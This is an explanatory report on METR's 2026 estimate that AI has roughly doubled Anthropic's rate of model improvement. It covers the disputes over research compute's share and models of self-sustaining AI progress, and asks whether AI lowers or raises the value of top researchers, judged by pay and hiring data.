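From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI speeds up the work of Anthropic as a whole, which a test with eight tasks cannot show. METR staff studied internal data on models, compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured this with Anthropic's version of a combined index of test scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other labs reduced the estimate to 1.4.

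METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, rivals could gain some valuable knowledge about using AI in research by hiring Anthropic's staff. METR added that much of the removed evidence it had seen had several plausible interpretations.

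Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers who work faster with AI have more ideas to test, so the lab has reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli used a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In that model, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, but the objection is sound, because METR's statement is about training compute and does not rule out a large effect from research compute.

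Other measures of AI's help are also hard to interpret. In another METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff estimated a gain of about four times from one model. Anthropic engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but AI may write longer programs than people do, and engineers may now write code that would not have been worth the effort before.

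Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires overall progress to be about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Four days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but said it was relying on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

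Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far AI is from driving its own progress without any growth in staff or chips. In their rough calculation, each one-point gain on a common index of AI ability would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn added the effect of choosing better experiments, which the first estimate left out, and found that progress could then sustain itself, but only if AI ran the entire lab. If a third of research spending still went on people, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic half of the assumptions.

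### Fewer experts, or more valuable ones

One reading of this evidence is that AI that can design experiments makes top researchers less necessary. Any lab can pay to use Claude Opus 5.5, so nobody should pay a large premium for a skill it matches, just as the premium in the bidding example vanished once a second researcher was as good as the first. Labs may keep stronger models for themselves, but then the advantage stays with the lab when an employee leaves.

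On the other view, AI makes the few people who direct it more valuable, at least for a time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent writing and running programs and ten spent deciding what to try. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, ten of which are still spent deciding. A researcher who can decide in eight days used to save 2% of the total time and now saves more than 10%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains an economic model of this kind, in which research needs many complementary tasks and the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. The researcher's advantage grows until AI can make the decisions equally well, and then it disappears.

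TasteVal suggests that AI has already reached that point for some decisions, such as which experiment to run next on a well-defined problem. AI has not been shown to have reached it for choosing the problem. If the second view is right, labs should come to pay more for people who can set a direction and less for people who are good at tuning a model once someone else has set it.

Data on pay and hiring by seniority would best show whether AI is replacing top researchers or making them more valuable. If it is replacing them, new offers to them should fall relative to other employees' pay, and labs should stop making huge counteroffers. If it is making them more valuable, their offers should rise while labs hire fewer junior researchers per dollar spent on compute. Contract lengths would also help, because a lab that expected AI to match a researcher within two years would have little reason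 to promise that person four years' pay.

No frontier lab publishes such figures. Anthropic's filings give only an average for all its staff. Its staff costs have fallen sharply as a share of revenue because revenue grew, and the company was still hiring quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for its own coding had risen 100-fold in six months. One would expect such a rise if AI were taking over researchers' work, but OpenAI did not say how large the share had become.

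Pay reports do not yet show top researchers' pay falling. Chinese companies were raising their offers in 2026 and paying doctoral interns at least $16,000 a month, which is hard to explain if AI had already made junior researchers unnecessary. Google and Meta have let some recruits' shares vest within months. Recruits may want this because they expect AI to match them soon, but most people would prefer to be paid early anyway. Pay may also respond slowly, since many current contracts were signed before December 2025, when the models' compute efficiency on TasteVal began to rise quickly.
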